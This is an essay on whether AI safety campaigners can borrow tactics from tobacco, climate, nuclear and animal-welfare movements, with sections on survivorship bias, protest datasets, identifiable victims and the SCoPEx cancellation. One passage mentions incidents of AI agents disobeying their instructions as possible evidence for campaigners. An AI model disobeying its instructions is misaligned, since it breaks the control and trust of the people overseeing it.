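# Where comparisons with past movements fail for AI safety advocacy

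## What past campaigns do AI safety advocates copy, and why?

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to get governments, companies or the public to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The gravest is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. Advocates disagree about how large that chance is and what to do about it. Some want testing and disclosure rules for frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable yet built. Others want a pause, a temporary halt to developing more capable models. The campaign group ControlAI goes further in *Superintelligent AI*, calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

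Most AI safety campaigners borrow their methods from older movements, especially tobacco control, the climate movement, the campaigns against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and farmed animal welfare. Whether this is wise depends on why the old tactics worked and whether those reasons hold for AI.

### From private access to public pressure

Insider advocates seek influence through expertise, jobs and private access to officials and companies, while outsiders use public pressure such as protest, boycotts, lawsuits and votes. Until 2023, AI safety advocates were almost entirely insiders. They did safety research inside the leading AI companies, took government posts or lobbied from think tanks, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (late 2025).

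This advocacy produced results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set transparency rules for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from the leading companies to evaluate models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included transparency rules and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), both of which safety advocates had pressed for. But the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

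The outsider campaigns began in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. A YouGov poll that week found that 58% to 61% of US adults were in favour, depending on the wording. The campaign group PauseAI formed soon afterwards. Its early protests were tiny. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, attributed this to temperament, telling a podcast that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

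By the autumn of 2026 the outsiders had a much wider range of tactics. Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked people to walk out on 20 October, and its partners included the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. Protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November. Two weeks later the climate group Extinction Rebellion and its partner Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people on a march through London (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

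Advocates of the outside route think the inside route has achieved all it can. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) argues that further attempts to persuade researchers and US officials have almost no value, because these people have already made up their minds. Industry money is another reason. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour the industry. Vael Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that the time left to slow AI is probably short and that donors have given grassroots groups far too little.

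The policy writer Anton Leicht takes the other side in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He would keep the expert advocacy and add narrow groups that each represent one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that backs laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Many people hold positions in between. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes as a model the British abolitionists, who lobbied parliamentarians while building popular support. Insider and outsider work can also support each other. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, PauseAI volunteers helped organise an emergency protest, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

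### The four models

AI safety advocates cite the campaign against tobacco because it exposed the doubt that cigarette companies had manufactured and took those companies to court. The companies could beat individual smokers by arguing about how much risk each had been willing to take. *Taming Tobacco* (Third Bit, 2026) explains that state governments avoided this argument by suing to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In 1998 the four biggest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys, agreeing to pay billions of dollars a year and accept tight limits on advertising, according to Talking Points Memo. More than 40% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s; by 2021, according to Faunalytics' *Learning From The Anti-Smoking Movement To Help Animals*, 16% did. Sirota's *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* (2023) reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder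 of the Future of Life Institute, has pointed to a study that likens technology companies to tobacco firms. In *Smokescreen* (2025), Hiscott fears that AI companies, which do much of the research on AI safety themselves, could use the tobacco companies' tactics.

The climate movement presses governments and fossil fuel companies, and its admirers in AI safety want its breadth. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel told them to copy the "panic, lobbying, and outrage" that work for climate activists. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that street protesters, activist shareholders and green candidates disagreed about a great deal but were held together by the shared goal of slowing and reversing warming. Protests over AI have no such common aim yet, and Social Change Lab called them "disparate and localized" in Waging Nonviolence (2025). The climate movement's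 gains are large but incomplete. Governments adopted a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and then the harder target of 1.5°C, but 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, a setback that a career climate campaigner recalls in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026).

AI activists took their current slogan, "freeze", from the campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She kept the proposal simple because she believed most people avoided technical arguments about individual weapons. Two years later about a million people marched to Central Park in New York to support a freeze. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) urges opponents of AI to follow that example. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) repeats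 the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The two governments never agreed to a freeze, but the US House of Representatives passed a non-binding version in 1983, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty abolishing their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Historians still argue over how much credit the marchers deserve. The separate movement against nuclear power had a clearer result in Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023 after decades of protest.

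Farmed animal welfare is less famous than the other three but more closely connected to AI safety, since some of the same donors fund both causes. Its targets are supermarkets, restaurant chains and food manufacturers, and its best-known tactic is the corporate campaign. A group asks a company for one specific change, such as buying only eggs from uncaged hens, and if the company refuses, the group protests and generates bad publicity until it agrees. Over about ten years, these campaigns and friendlier negotiations won roughly 3,000 corporate policies. Of the companies whose cage-free deadline had passed, 88% had kept their promise. Several people in AI safety have proposed a counterpart to the Humane League, one of the groups that run these campaigns, and a former Humane League campaigner set out to explore the idea. The campaigner says a company gives in when holding out would cost it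 more than making the change.

### How to test a comparison

A list of past victories is a poor guide until someone explains why each tactic worked. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* offers AI activists such a list, but even it warns against relying too heavily on a single case. A more careful advocate explains step by step how a tactic worked, lists its enabling conditions (the facts about the target or setting that it depended on), and checks whether AI meets them today.

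Many countries require graphic warnings on cigarette packs, with photographs of diseased lungs and mouths. A smoker sees the picture every time he reaches for a cigarette, thinks about his own lungs, and may eventually quit, which lowers his risk. The tactic therefore needs a buyer who bears the harm, can quit, and becomes safer by quitting. It works better if the buyer already wants to quit, as most smokers do. *epistemic humility vs tobacco abolition* quotes the School for Moral Ambition as saying that more than two-thirds of smokers want to quit and over half have seriously tried.

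AI fails this test on the last of the three conditions. Anyone can stop using a chatbot, but they will face practically the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe as before, and so will a neighbour who never had an account. When one customer leaves, the developer loses a few dollars a month, and the most capable models don't change.

A current counterpart to this example is the hunger strike that Elliot Callender, aged 22, began outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in late November 2026. He was protesting against recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable successors. He was there on his tenth day without food (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Callender said he would end the strike if any one of eight conditions was met. One was a warning on every Anthropic product under the heading "AI might kill everyone", according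 to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Anthropic had already told investors of this possibility in its share prospectus.

Callender's label would fail as a health warning because readers can't make themselves safe by quitting the product. It might still have some effect as a political message, since a frightened user can call a legislator, and Callender has asked Californians to call the governor's office. But for that to work, readers must believe the label, care enough to act, and be able to reach an official with the power to help, and the success of warnings on cigarette packs is not evidence that any of these conditions would hold.

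People can't escape AI's risk by quitting, which makes the warning on cigarette packs a poor model for AI safety advocates but doesn't rule out some other tobacco tactics. In 1988 California began the first statewide tobacco control programme, funded by 20% of the revenue from a cigarette tax increase, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007). A similar levy on AI would need a product with taxable sales and a government willing to tax it, but it wouldn't depend on buyers being able to avoid the harm by quitting. The inescapable risk also strengthens the case for copying the campaign for indoor smoking bans. Those bans were justified by the harm smoke did to people who had never chosen to smoke, and an AI catastrophe would likewise harm people who had never used a chatbot.

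The lawsuits over treatment costs are hard to copy for a different reason. They relied on bills the states could produce, and no such bills exist for a catastrophe that has not happened, however many people it would hurt. A general verdict that AI is "like tobacco" or "unlike tobacco" is therefore of little use to a campaigner, because each tactic depends on its own conditions, and a difference between AI and tobacco may matter a great deal to one tactic and not at all to another.

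The differences that bear on the borrowed tactics are these:

- The worst harm from AI has no victims yet who could testify, sue or appear in a photograph.
- A disaster large enough to change minds might be too large to recover from.
- Frontier models change within months, whereas past movements usually needed decades.
- Governments treat AI as a strategic asset and fear falling behind rivals.
- Leading AI companies talk openly about the danger. Tobacco executives asked for more research instead, a contrast that AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* draws.
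- More than a billion people use AI, and many of them value it.
- A demand simple enough for a placard may not fit a technology whose technical details keep shifting.
- Donors pay for much of AI safety advocacy, which has few members of its own.
- AI has not yet hardened into a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change did.

Some differences favour the advocates. Climate change has billions of emitters, while a handful of companies and a dozen or two states matter for frontier AI, at least for now. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, suggests this might make AI the more tractable problem.

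## Do the famous successes give a fair picture of what works?

Campaigners who borrow from past movements usually choose ones that won. This risks survivorship bias, the error of learning only from successes, which can make a tactic look effective when it did nothing.

Suppose 200 campaigns try to restrict a dangerous product, and 20 win. Sixteen of the winners hold mass protests, and so do 144 of the 180 losers.

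| Invented campaigns | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mass protest | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| Without mass protest | 4 | 36 | 10% |

In this invented world, a campaign has a 10% chance of winning whether or not it protests. Of the 20 winners, 80% protested, because protest is common among all campaigns. A researcher who studies only the winners finds that 80% figure and may well advise the next campaign to protest.

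The 80% figure is possible whether groups that protest succeed more or less often than groups that don't. With the same winners, if 162 of the losers protested, the success rate would be 9% with protest and 18% without it. If only 90 of the losers protested, the rates would be 15% and 4%. The winners are the same in all three versions, so a researcher can distinguish the versions only by counting how many losers protested and how many didn't. Even a full count wouldn't prove that protest causes success, since groups that protest may also have more supporters or weaker opponents.

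### Claimed credit and chosen cases

Stories of successful movements are also distorted. Backspace's *Myths and Movements* (2012) quotes the scholars David Meyer and Deana Rohlinger on "mythic accounts" that shorten the years a movement spent preparing and leave out how governments and political organisations helped start it. An activist who learns from such an account will expect results too soon and may not look for allies in office.

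Even honest observers find it hard to tell how much credit a movement deserves. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998), a review of research on what movements achieve, gives the example of East Germany. In January 1989 a demonstration in Leipzig drew 150 to 200 people, and by the autumn the Monday marches were drawing between 110,000 and 450,000. The regime fell, but Gorbachev's reforms and the cracks in the alliance of Communist states had weakened it, and without those changes the marches might never have grown so large. Giugni points out that a politician might have intervened behind the scenes even in a seemingly much simpler case, the 1995 campaign over the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation that Shell planned to destroy. Greenpeace called a boycott, sales fell within days and Shell gave in. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunity* lists parties, the media, public opinion and interest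 groups among the other forces that may have produced a change that a movement takes credit for.

Authors who already favour a tactic also distort the picture by looking for cases that support it. Stop AI, a group that favours civil disobedience, says on its website that "History has shown us that non-violent movements can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Extinction Rebellion reasoned similarly. Its co-founder Roger Hallam claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months, and its handbook cited the suffragettes, the US civil rights movement and Indian independence. After three years of protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. In *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (2021), Jamie Harris suggests that it fell short partly because the leaders of those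 older movements were fighting for their own rights, whereas environmentalists mostly act on behalf of others.

Extinction Rebellion also built its strategy on the "3.5% rule", the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's observation that governments almost never survived once 3.5% of the population had actively joined a campaign against them. Waging Nonviolence notes that the rule describes the past, has failed at least twice, and comes mainly from campaigns against regimes in the Global South. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people, while PauseAI's rally in November 2026 drew about 1,000.

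### Harrison's precedents for restraint

Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) is the closest thing to a catalogue of precedents for AI protest. It responds to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose book *The Coming Wave* asks whether humanity has ever refused a technology of this kind and concludes that slowing down is not an option. Suleyman reasons from general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity, which eventually spread everywhere. Harrison considers these a poor guide to whether anyone can restrain AI, because individual tinkerers developed electricity, whereas a handful of very rich companies build frontier models, amid rivalry between the United States and China.

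Harrison therefore compares technologies on two sets of features. The first covers what drives development: who builds the technology, and its academic, strategic, commercial and public value. The second covers why people want restraint: whether the feared harm is present or future, whether it might be catastrophic, whether an event has already demonstrated it, and how much the public would give up. He then looks for cases with similar features in which protest might have mattered. He counts open letters and other public advocacy as protest, as well as marches.

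For each case he estimates how far protest changed the outcome:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
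| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Specific UK emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs (chemicals that destroy ozone), late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified (GM) crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |

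Each figure is the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them, and the range reflects Harrison's uncertainty. If Reagan had a 30% chance of changing course without the marches, Harrison's estimate would mean that they raised it to between 50% and 70%. It does not mean that protesters deserve 20–40% of the credit, or that a protest against AI has a 20–40% chance of success.

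Harrison first defined the figure as 100% minus the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that this treats success as certain once people protest. If an event had a 60% chance with or without protest, the formula would attribute 40 percentage points to the protest even though it had no effect. Harrison then corrected the definition.

The numbers are informed guesses. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case except GM crops, which he covered in a longer, separate study, *Go Mobilize*. He warns that he may have missed important history and discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

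A more serious problem is that every row records a restraint that happened. Harrison did exclude some cancelled projects. He left out the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that lost its government funding in 1971, because rising costs and technical trouble may have mattered more than the groups lobbying against it. But he has no row for a technology that spread despite protests. Mikhail Samin, another reader, thought AI resembled the railways, which also drew protests, and feared that campaigners would learn the wrong lessons from GM crops and nuclear power. Harrison wasn't sure the comparison held, but agreed that the railways would make an interesting case.

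The missing failures matter even if each estimate is right. If protest added 30 points in one contest and nothing in nine others like it, someone deciding whether to protest should expect an average gain of 3 points.

There is also an error in the other direction, which a commenter raised and Harrison accepted. When a society rejects a technology, people later tend to assume it was never viable, so some real victories for restraint may have been forgotten, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

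Some of Harrison's comparisons are also out of date, and the GM campaign is a less close match than it was when he wrote in 2023. He judged then that AI companies probably lobbied less than the biotechnology industry, which spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. He also put the number of AI users in the hundreds of millions. Since then, Leading the Future alone has had more than $100 million to spend, and AI has passed a billion users.

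### The Sentience Institute's movements

Harris works at the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to extend moral concern to new groups, especially farmed animals. Unlike Harrison's list, the institute's case studies include movements that did badly. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, 2021) combines five of these studies, on the British campaign against slavery, the US campaigns against abortion and the death penalty, the US prisoners' rights movement and the international Fair Trade movement. It adds other researchers' studies of children's rights, environmentalism, climate change and further antislavery campaigns.

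The institute chose cases that resembled the animal movement. It preferred movements that allies lead on behalf of others, so it gave low priority to civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence. This preference makes sense for animal advocacy, since animals cannot organise, but it fits AI safety less well because an AI catastrophe would threaten the campaigners too.

Harris scored each movement on how much it changed institutions, individual behaviour and public opinion, and on how far the institutions it targeted accepted it. He also recorded his rough impression of how each movement had divided its resources among tactics, then looked for correlations with success. The more successful movements tended to put more of their resources into education and changing attitudes, and less into corporate campaigns. He also compared periods within single movements and found that change was more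 likely when credible professional groups took up the cause before the general public did. In Britain, for instance, members of parliament led the abolitionists before the movement sought mass support. Other cases suggested that legislators can act without public support and, less strongly, that making an issue prominent can make a law harder to pass.

The evidence for this list is thin, which matters because AI safety's insiders will like most of it. Harris had only about ten movements and 43 measures. Those measures make 903 possible pairs, and if none were truly related, about 45 would still pass his test of statistical significance by chance. He did not test every pair, and he left out some significant results that he thought misleading. He treats the statistics as one aid to judgement among several. Animal Charity Evaluators produced the studies of children's rights and environmentalism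 but has since discontinued the project. Its *Social Movement Analysis* now carries a notice that the work no longer represents the quality of the organization's current research.

The correlation between corporate campaigns and poor results can also be misleading. Movements may turn to companies because legislatures have shut them out, and that exclusion would explain both the tactic and the poor results. Harris himself cites other evidence that corporate campaigns for farmed animals have been highly cost-effective in the short run.

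### Datasets that include the losers

One larger collection of cases is *The Strategy of Social Protest*, in which the sociologist William Gamson followed 53 American groups that challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether opponents came to accept each group as legitimate and whether it won new advantages for the people it represented. Giugni reports that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that groups also did better if they were centralised, had no internal splits, or offered members personal benefits for taking part. Later researchers who reanalysed the data confirmed much of this and found that groups did better when they did not try to displace their opponents. However, Jack Goldstone, who also reanalysed the data, doubted Gamson's findings and put more weight on the political setting.

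If these patterns held for AI, a group with one narrow demand that lets the companies keep operating, such as testing before release, would be more likely to succeed than a group that wants to close them down. But Gamson studied only American groups, his data stop in 1945, and he did not set out to sample disputes over technology.

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built the best-known dataset for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than twice as often as violent ones. The data include failures, but perhaps not all of them. A peaceful campaign that fizzles out may go unrecorded because it lacks the deaths and headlines of a failed armed uprising. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) names this problem after the drunk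 who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Fabrice Lehoucq had earlier found 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

Dworschak reran the book's eight main statistical models and found no significant advantage for nonviolence in three of them. He then took the fullest model that still showed a significant advantage and added one failed nonviolent campaign, drawn from cases that the original analysis had dropped because of missing data. He repeated this 10,000 times with different draws, and in most runs the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

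The original result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, so a small change was enough to make it insignificant, which doesn't show that the effect is absent. The result also held up better when Dworschak stopped adjusting for the size of campaigns. Leaving out that adjustment is reasonable, because drawing large crowds is part of how nonviolence is supposed to work. He thinks the evidence might at most suggest that violence and nonviolence are equally effective.

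Other researchers have revised the success rate. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, Anisin (2020) added nineteenth-century campaigns and others that had been overlooked, and put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48%. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, accept some of his points and dispute others. Holmberg, then a graduate student at Uppsala University, reports that the advantage of nonviolent over violent campaigns has shrunk since the 1990s.

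In Gamson's data, by contrast, groups that used violent and disruptive tactics succeeded more often. Violent strikes did worse than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but a study of French strikes found the opposite. An author who favours a particular tactic can therefore find a serious dataset to support it.

The larger difficulty for AI safety is that most of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied targeted governments. A government falls when enough soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying it. An AI company needs engineers, investors, electricity and legal permission, and few of the people who march against it supply any of these. Advocates may learn something from the dataset about how to attract a crowd, but they cannot use it to estimate the odds that a crowd will stop a data centre or a training run.

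Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet came closer to the right kind of sample. They chose 20 American communities where someone had proposed a large energy project that regulators considered environmentally risky, without knowing whether anyone had objected. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, reports that only one community produced an opposition movement, which was short-lived. That community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests in the sample. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for the jobs. The famous fights over power stations therefore make opposition to risky projects look more common than it is. But the study is mainly about whether movements form, so it offers little guidance on which ones win.

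No comparable study starts from a list of contested technologies, with and without protest, and follows each to its outcome. Without one, nobody can reliably estimate how often campaigns like those against AI succeed.

### Victories that came undone

Campaigns that win and then lose are especially easy to miscount. Early in the twentieth century, several American states abolished the death penalty and then brought it back, and some never abolished it again. In 1972 abolitionists won a far bigger victory when the Supreme Court, in *Furman v. Georgia*, struck down the death penalty laws then in force. In a strong backlash, states wrote new laws, and in 1976 the Court upheld several. Lawyers had drafted a model code partly to challenge capital punishment, but it helped the states write and defend these new laws.

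Harris found similar problems with milder reforms. American prisoners won court cases over their living conditions, but the litigation may have encouraged prison building, and the movement did little to slow the growth of the prison population. Fair Trade campaigners made their label widely known but did not greatly change what most people buy, and their dealings with large companies seem to have lowered the label's standards.

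AI safety advocates have already had a reversal of their own, when President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked. A researcher who ended their study at the end of 2024 would have counted the order as a success for insider advocacy.

### What one success can prove

Campaigners have a good reply to all this. They often face the objection that nobody can stop a profitable or powerful technology, and a single counterexample refutes that claim, however many other attempts failed. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, for example, argues that because treaties banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, a treaty can ban superhuman AI too.

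The first half of the argument is sound, but no single precedent is enough to support the second. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and a ban on superintelligence would also have to come that early, but no large civilian industry depended on those weapons. CFCs did have a large industry behind them, but by the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont stood to profit from substitutes, and the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier models. He also accepts another reader's point that people were already using CFCs, nuclear weapons and GM crops when they began to refuse them, and that waiting until AI is in use may be too late. The precedents show societies overcoming these obstacles one at a time but never all together, although every new kind of restraint lacked a precedent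 the first time.

The reply supports a pause better than a permanent ban. Suleyman counts the Japanese shogunate as a failure because its policy of shutting out the world eventually collapsed, but the policy lasted for almost 300 years. Harrison asks how long the long run is, and argues that even a short halt to AI development might be vital. A temporary success elsewhere is a fair precedent for a temporary halt, but it offers much less support to Stop AI, the group UnHerd covers, which wants a permanent international ban. The shogunate's rulers also made the decision themselves, so their example is evidence that restraint can happen but not that protesters can bring it about.

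A single success also does not show how likely a tactic is to work. Even a one-in-ten chance may be well worth taking when the alternative might be extinction, but advocates have limited money and volunteers, and knowing that a movement once won does not help them choose between a march, a lawsuit and a meeting with a senator.

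## Can people be mobilised against a catastrophe that has no victims yet?

Tobacco campaigners could put a man with lung cancer in front of a jury or a television camera. AI safety advocates can't do the same for the harm they fear most, because nobody has yet died in an AI catastrophe. How much this weakens them depends on what victims did for the older movements. The experiments behind the popular view that people respond to individual victims but not to statistics have held up badly, and victims may have mattered more for other reasons.

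### Does a cause need a face?

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), an essay on what governments should spend to prevent deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that strangers would flood the post office with small change. He then imagined a report that hospitals in Massachusetts will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths. He thought few people would "drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". The tax might save more lives than the operation, but nobody could identify the people it saved. Psychologists now call this the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to care more about one named person, or give more to help them, than for a statistic.

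Schelling's girl differs from the hospital patients in several ways, since readers know her age, she is alone, and her death is near. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, isolated one further difference, which is whether the victim has already been determined. In their experiment, participants who kept a sum of money could share it with others who lost theirs, whom they knew only by number. They gave more when the losers' numbers had already been drawn than when the draw was still to come. Similarly, in an appeal for Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for poor families, donors gave more if they read that the charity had already selected a family than if they read that it would select one later, although nobody learned anything about the family. This difference bears most directly on AI, because it is not yet settled who the victims of an AI catastrophe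 would be.

In the best-known experiment, described in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in a survey about technology products. Each person received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters gave only statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi affected three million children. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. On average, people gave $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about Rokia.

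Half of the participants had first read a lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave Rokia only $1.36. They gave the statistical victims $1.26, which was hardly more than people gave without the lesson. In another experiment, with 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia, $1.14 when it gave only the figures, and $1.43 when it contained both. Small and colleagues concluded that calculation reduces sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for large numbers of people. If so, a campaigner who follows a moving story with an estimate of the death toll may undo the story's effect.

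Later evidence is much less favourable. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from earlier experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping. This means that a random person who saw the identified victim would give more than a random person who did not about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect appeared mainly when the appeal asked for money and showed a single poor child who bore little blame for the problem.

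Maier, Wong and Feldman then reanalysed the same results and found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Their corrected estimate was 0.002, practically zero. They also repeated the Rokia experiment with hypothetical donations and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online archive of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and marks it as failed. Other researchers reran a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov with 1,835 Americans, who read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details changed how much people said they would give.

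Both replications used hypothetical donations, so a photograph might still affect real gifts. But one study in the 2016 collection had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of only 0.004. The claim that a cause needs an identifiable victim has therefore lost most of its experimental support. Its supporters can still cite Baby Jessica, a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and received more than $700,000 from the public. But relying on her case is another example of survivorship bias, because many photographed children attract no money.

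Advocates may also gain little by raising the possible death toll from millions to billions. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people helped less as the number of victims grew. The replication with the sick children found neither this decline nor greater giving to eight children than to one. Human extinction might be an exception. Small and colleagues cite research showing that people respond to proportions, so that ten deaths in a community of 200 cause more alarm than ten among many millions. Extinction would kill everyone, including the people advocates are trying to persuade, and experiments on giving to strangers can't show how people respond to a threat to themselves.

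### What victims did for earlier campaigns

A photograph in a charity letter can arouse sympathy, but real victims also provide evidence that the harm exists. They can sue, and they and their families have a reason to keep campaigning for years.

Norma Broin, an American flight attendant who had never smoked, developed lung cancer after years of working in smoky cabins. In 1991 she led a lawsuit against the tobacco companies on behalf of other flight attendants. The companies usually argued that smokers had accepted the risk, but that defence could hardly work against Broin. In 1997 they settled, agreeing to put $300 million into a medical research foundation.

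Opponents of nuclear testing found victims in peacetime. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific landed on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The men fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. A few years later, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth and measuring how much strontium-90, a radioactive substance released by the tests, they contained. The children were not ill, but their parents could see that the fallout had already reached their own families.

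The teeth are a better precedent for AI than the fishermen, because measuring them made a future harm visible. Tests that reveal dangerous abilities in a model, or incidents in which AI agents disobey their instructions, might do something similar. But these show how hazardous a model is, whereas the teeth showed that particular children had absorbed something harmful.

The fallout campaign also shows that when a movement relies on existing victims, it may win action only on the harm that affects them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which dealt with fallout, the harm that had victims. They went on testing underground, and the danger of nuclear war, which had no new victims, remained.

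Farm animals cannot testify, so campaigners send investigators to work at farms and slaughterhouses with hidden cameras. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released footage of workers at a California slaughterhouse using forklifts to move cows that were too sick to stand, and the company recalled 143 million pounds of beef. Several American states later made secret filming on farms a crime, which suggests that the industry considered the films effective. AI safety advocates cannot gather similar footage of an AI catastrophe because it has not happened yet.

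### How opponents stopped an experiment that had hurt nobody

The most useful counterexample comes from solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Researchers at Harvard, led by Frank Keutsch, planned a small test called the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon would release up to about two kilograms of material such as chalk dust about 20 kilometres up, then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. In December 2020 the team announced a first flight for the following June from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. That flight would test only the balloon and its instruments and release no particles.

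The flight endangered almost nobody, but its opponents argued that research could make full-scale geoengineering more likely and that the hope of a technical fix could weaken efforts to cut emissions. A world that came to depend on the particles would also warm very quickly if the releases stopped. Like the risk from AI, this danger was global, uncertain and years away.

But Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-western Russia. On 24 February 2021, the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee to demand that it cancel the flight. They set out the global dangers and objected that the researchers had arranged a test in Sweden without consulting the Saami, the Swedish public or the Swedish authorities. On 31 March, the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had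 consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight. That June, the Saami Council and about 30 other Indigenous groups asked Harvard to abandon SCoPEx. Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024.

Harrison's high estimate of what protest contributed dates from 2023, after the flight had fallen through but before the project formally ended. The decision on the flight came soon after the letter, which supports a high estimate of protest's effect on that decision. The project ended three years later, so it is harder to say what ended it.

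The opponents of SCoPEx won even though nobody had been injured. But the Saami could say they had already been wronged, because the researchers had made plans for their land without asking them. This complaint about consent would have been just as strong if the balloon were perfectly safe. It also came from an established council that could speak for the Saami, and it concerned a particular place and date. The researchers had little to lose by giving way, because SCoPEx earned no revenue and its advisory committee existed partly to hear such objections. The victory also did not stop the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, from releasing balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without consulting anyone.

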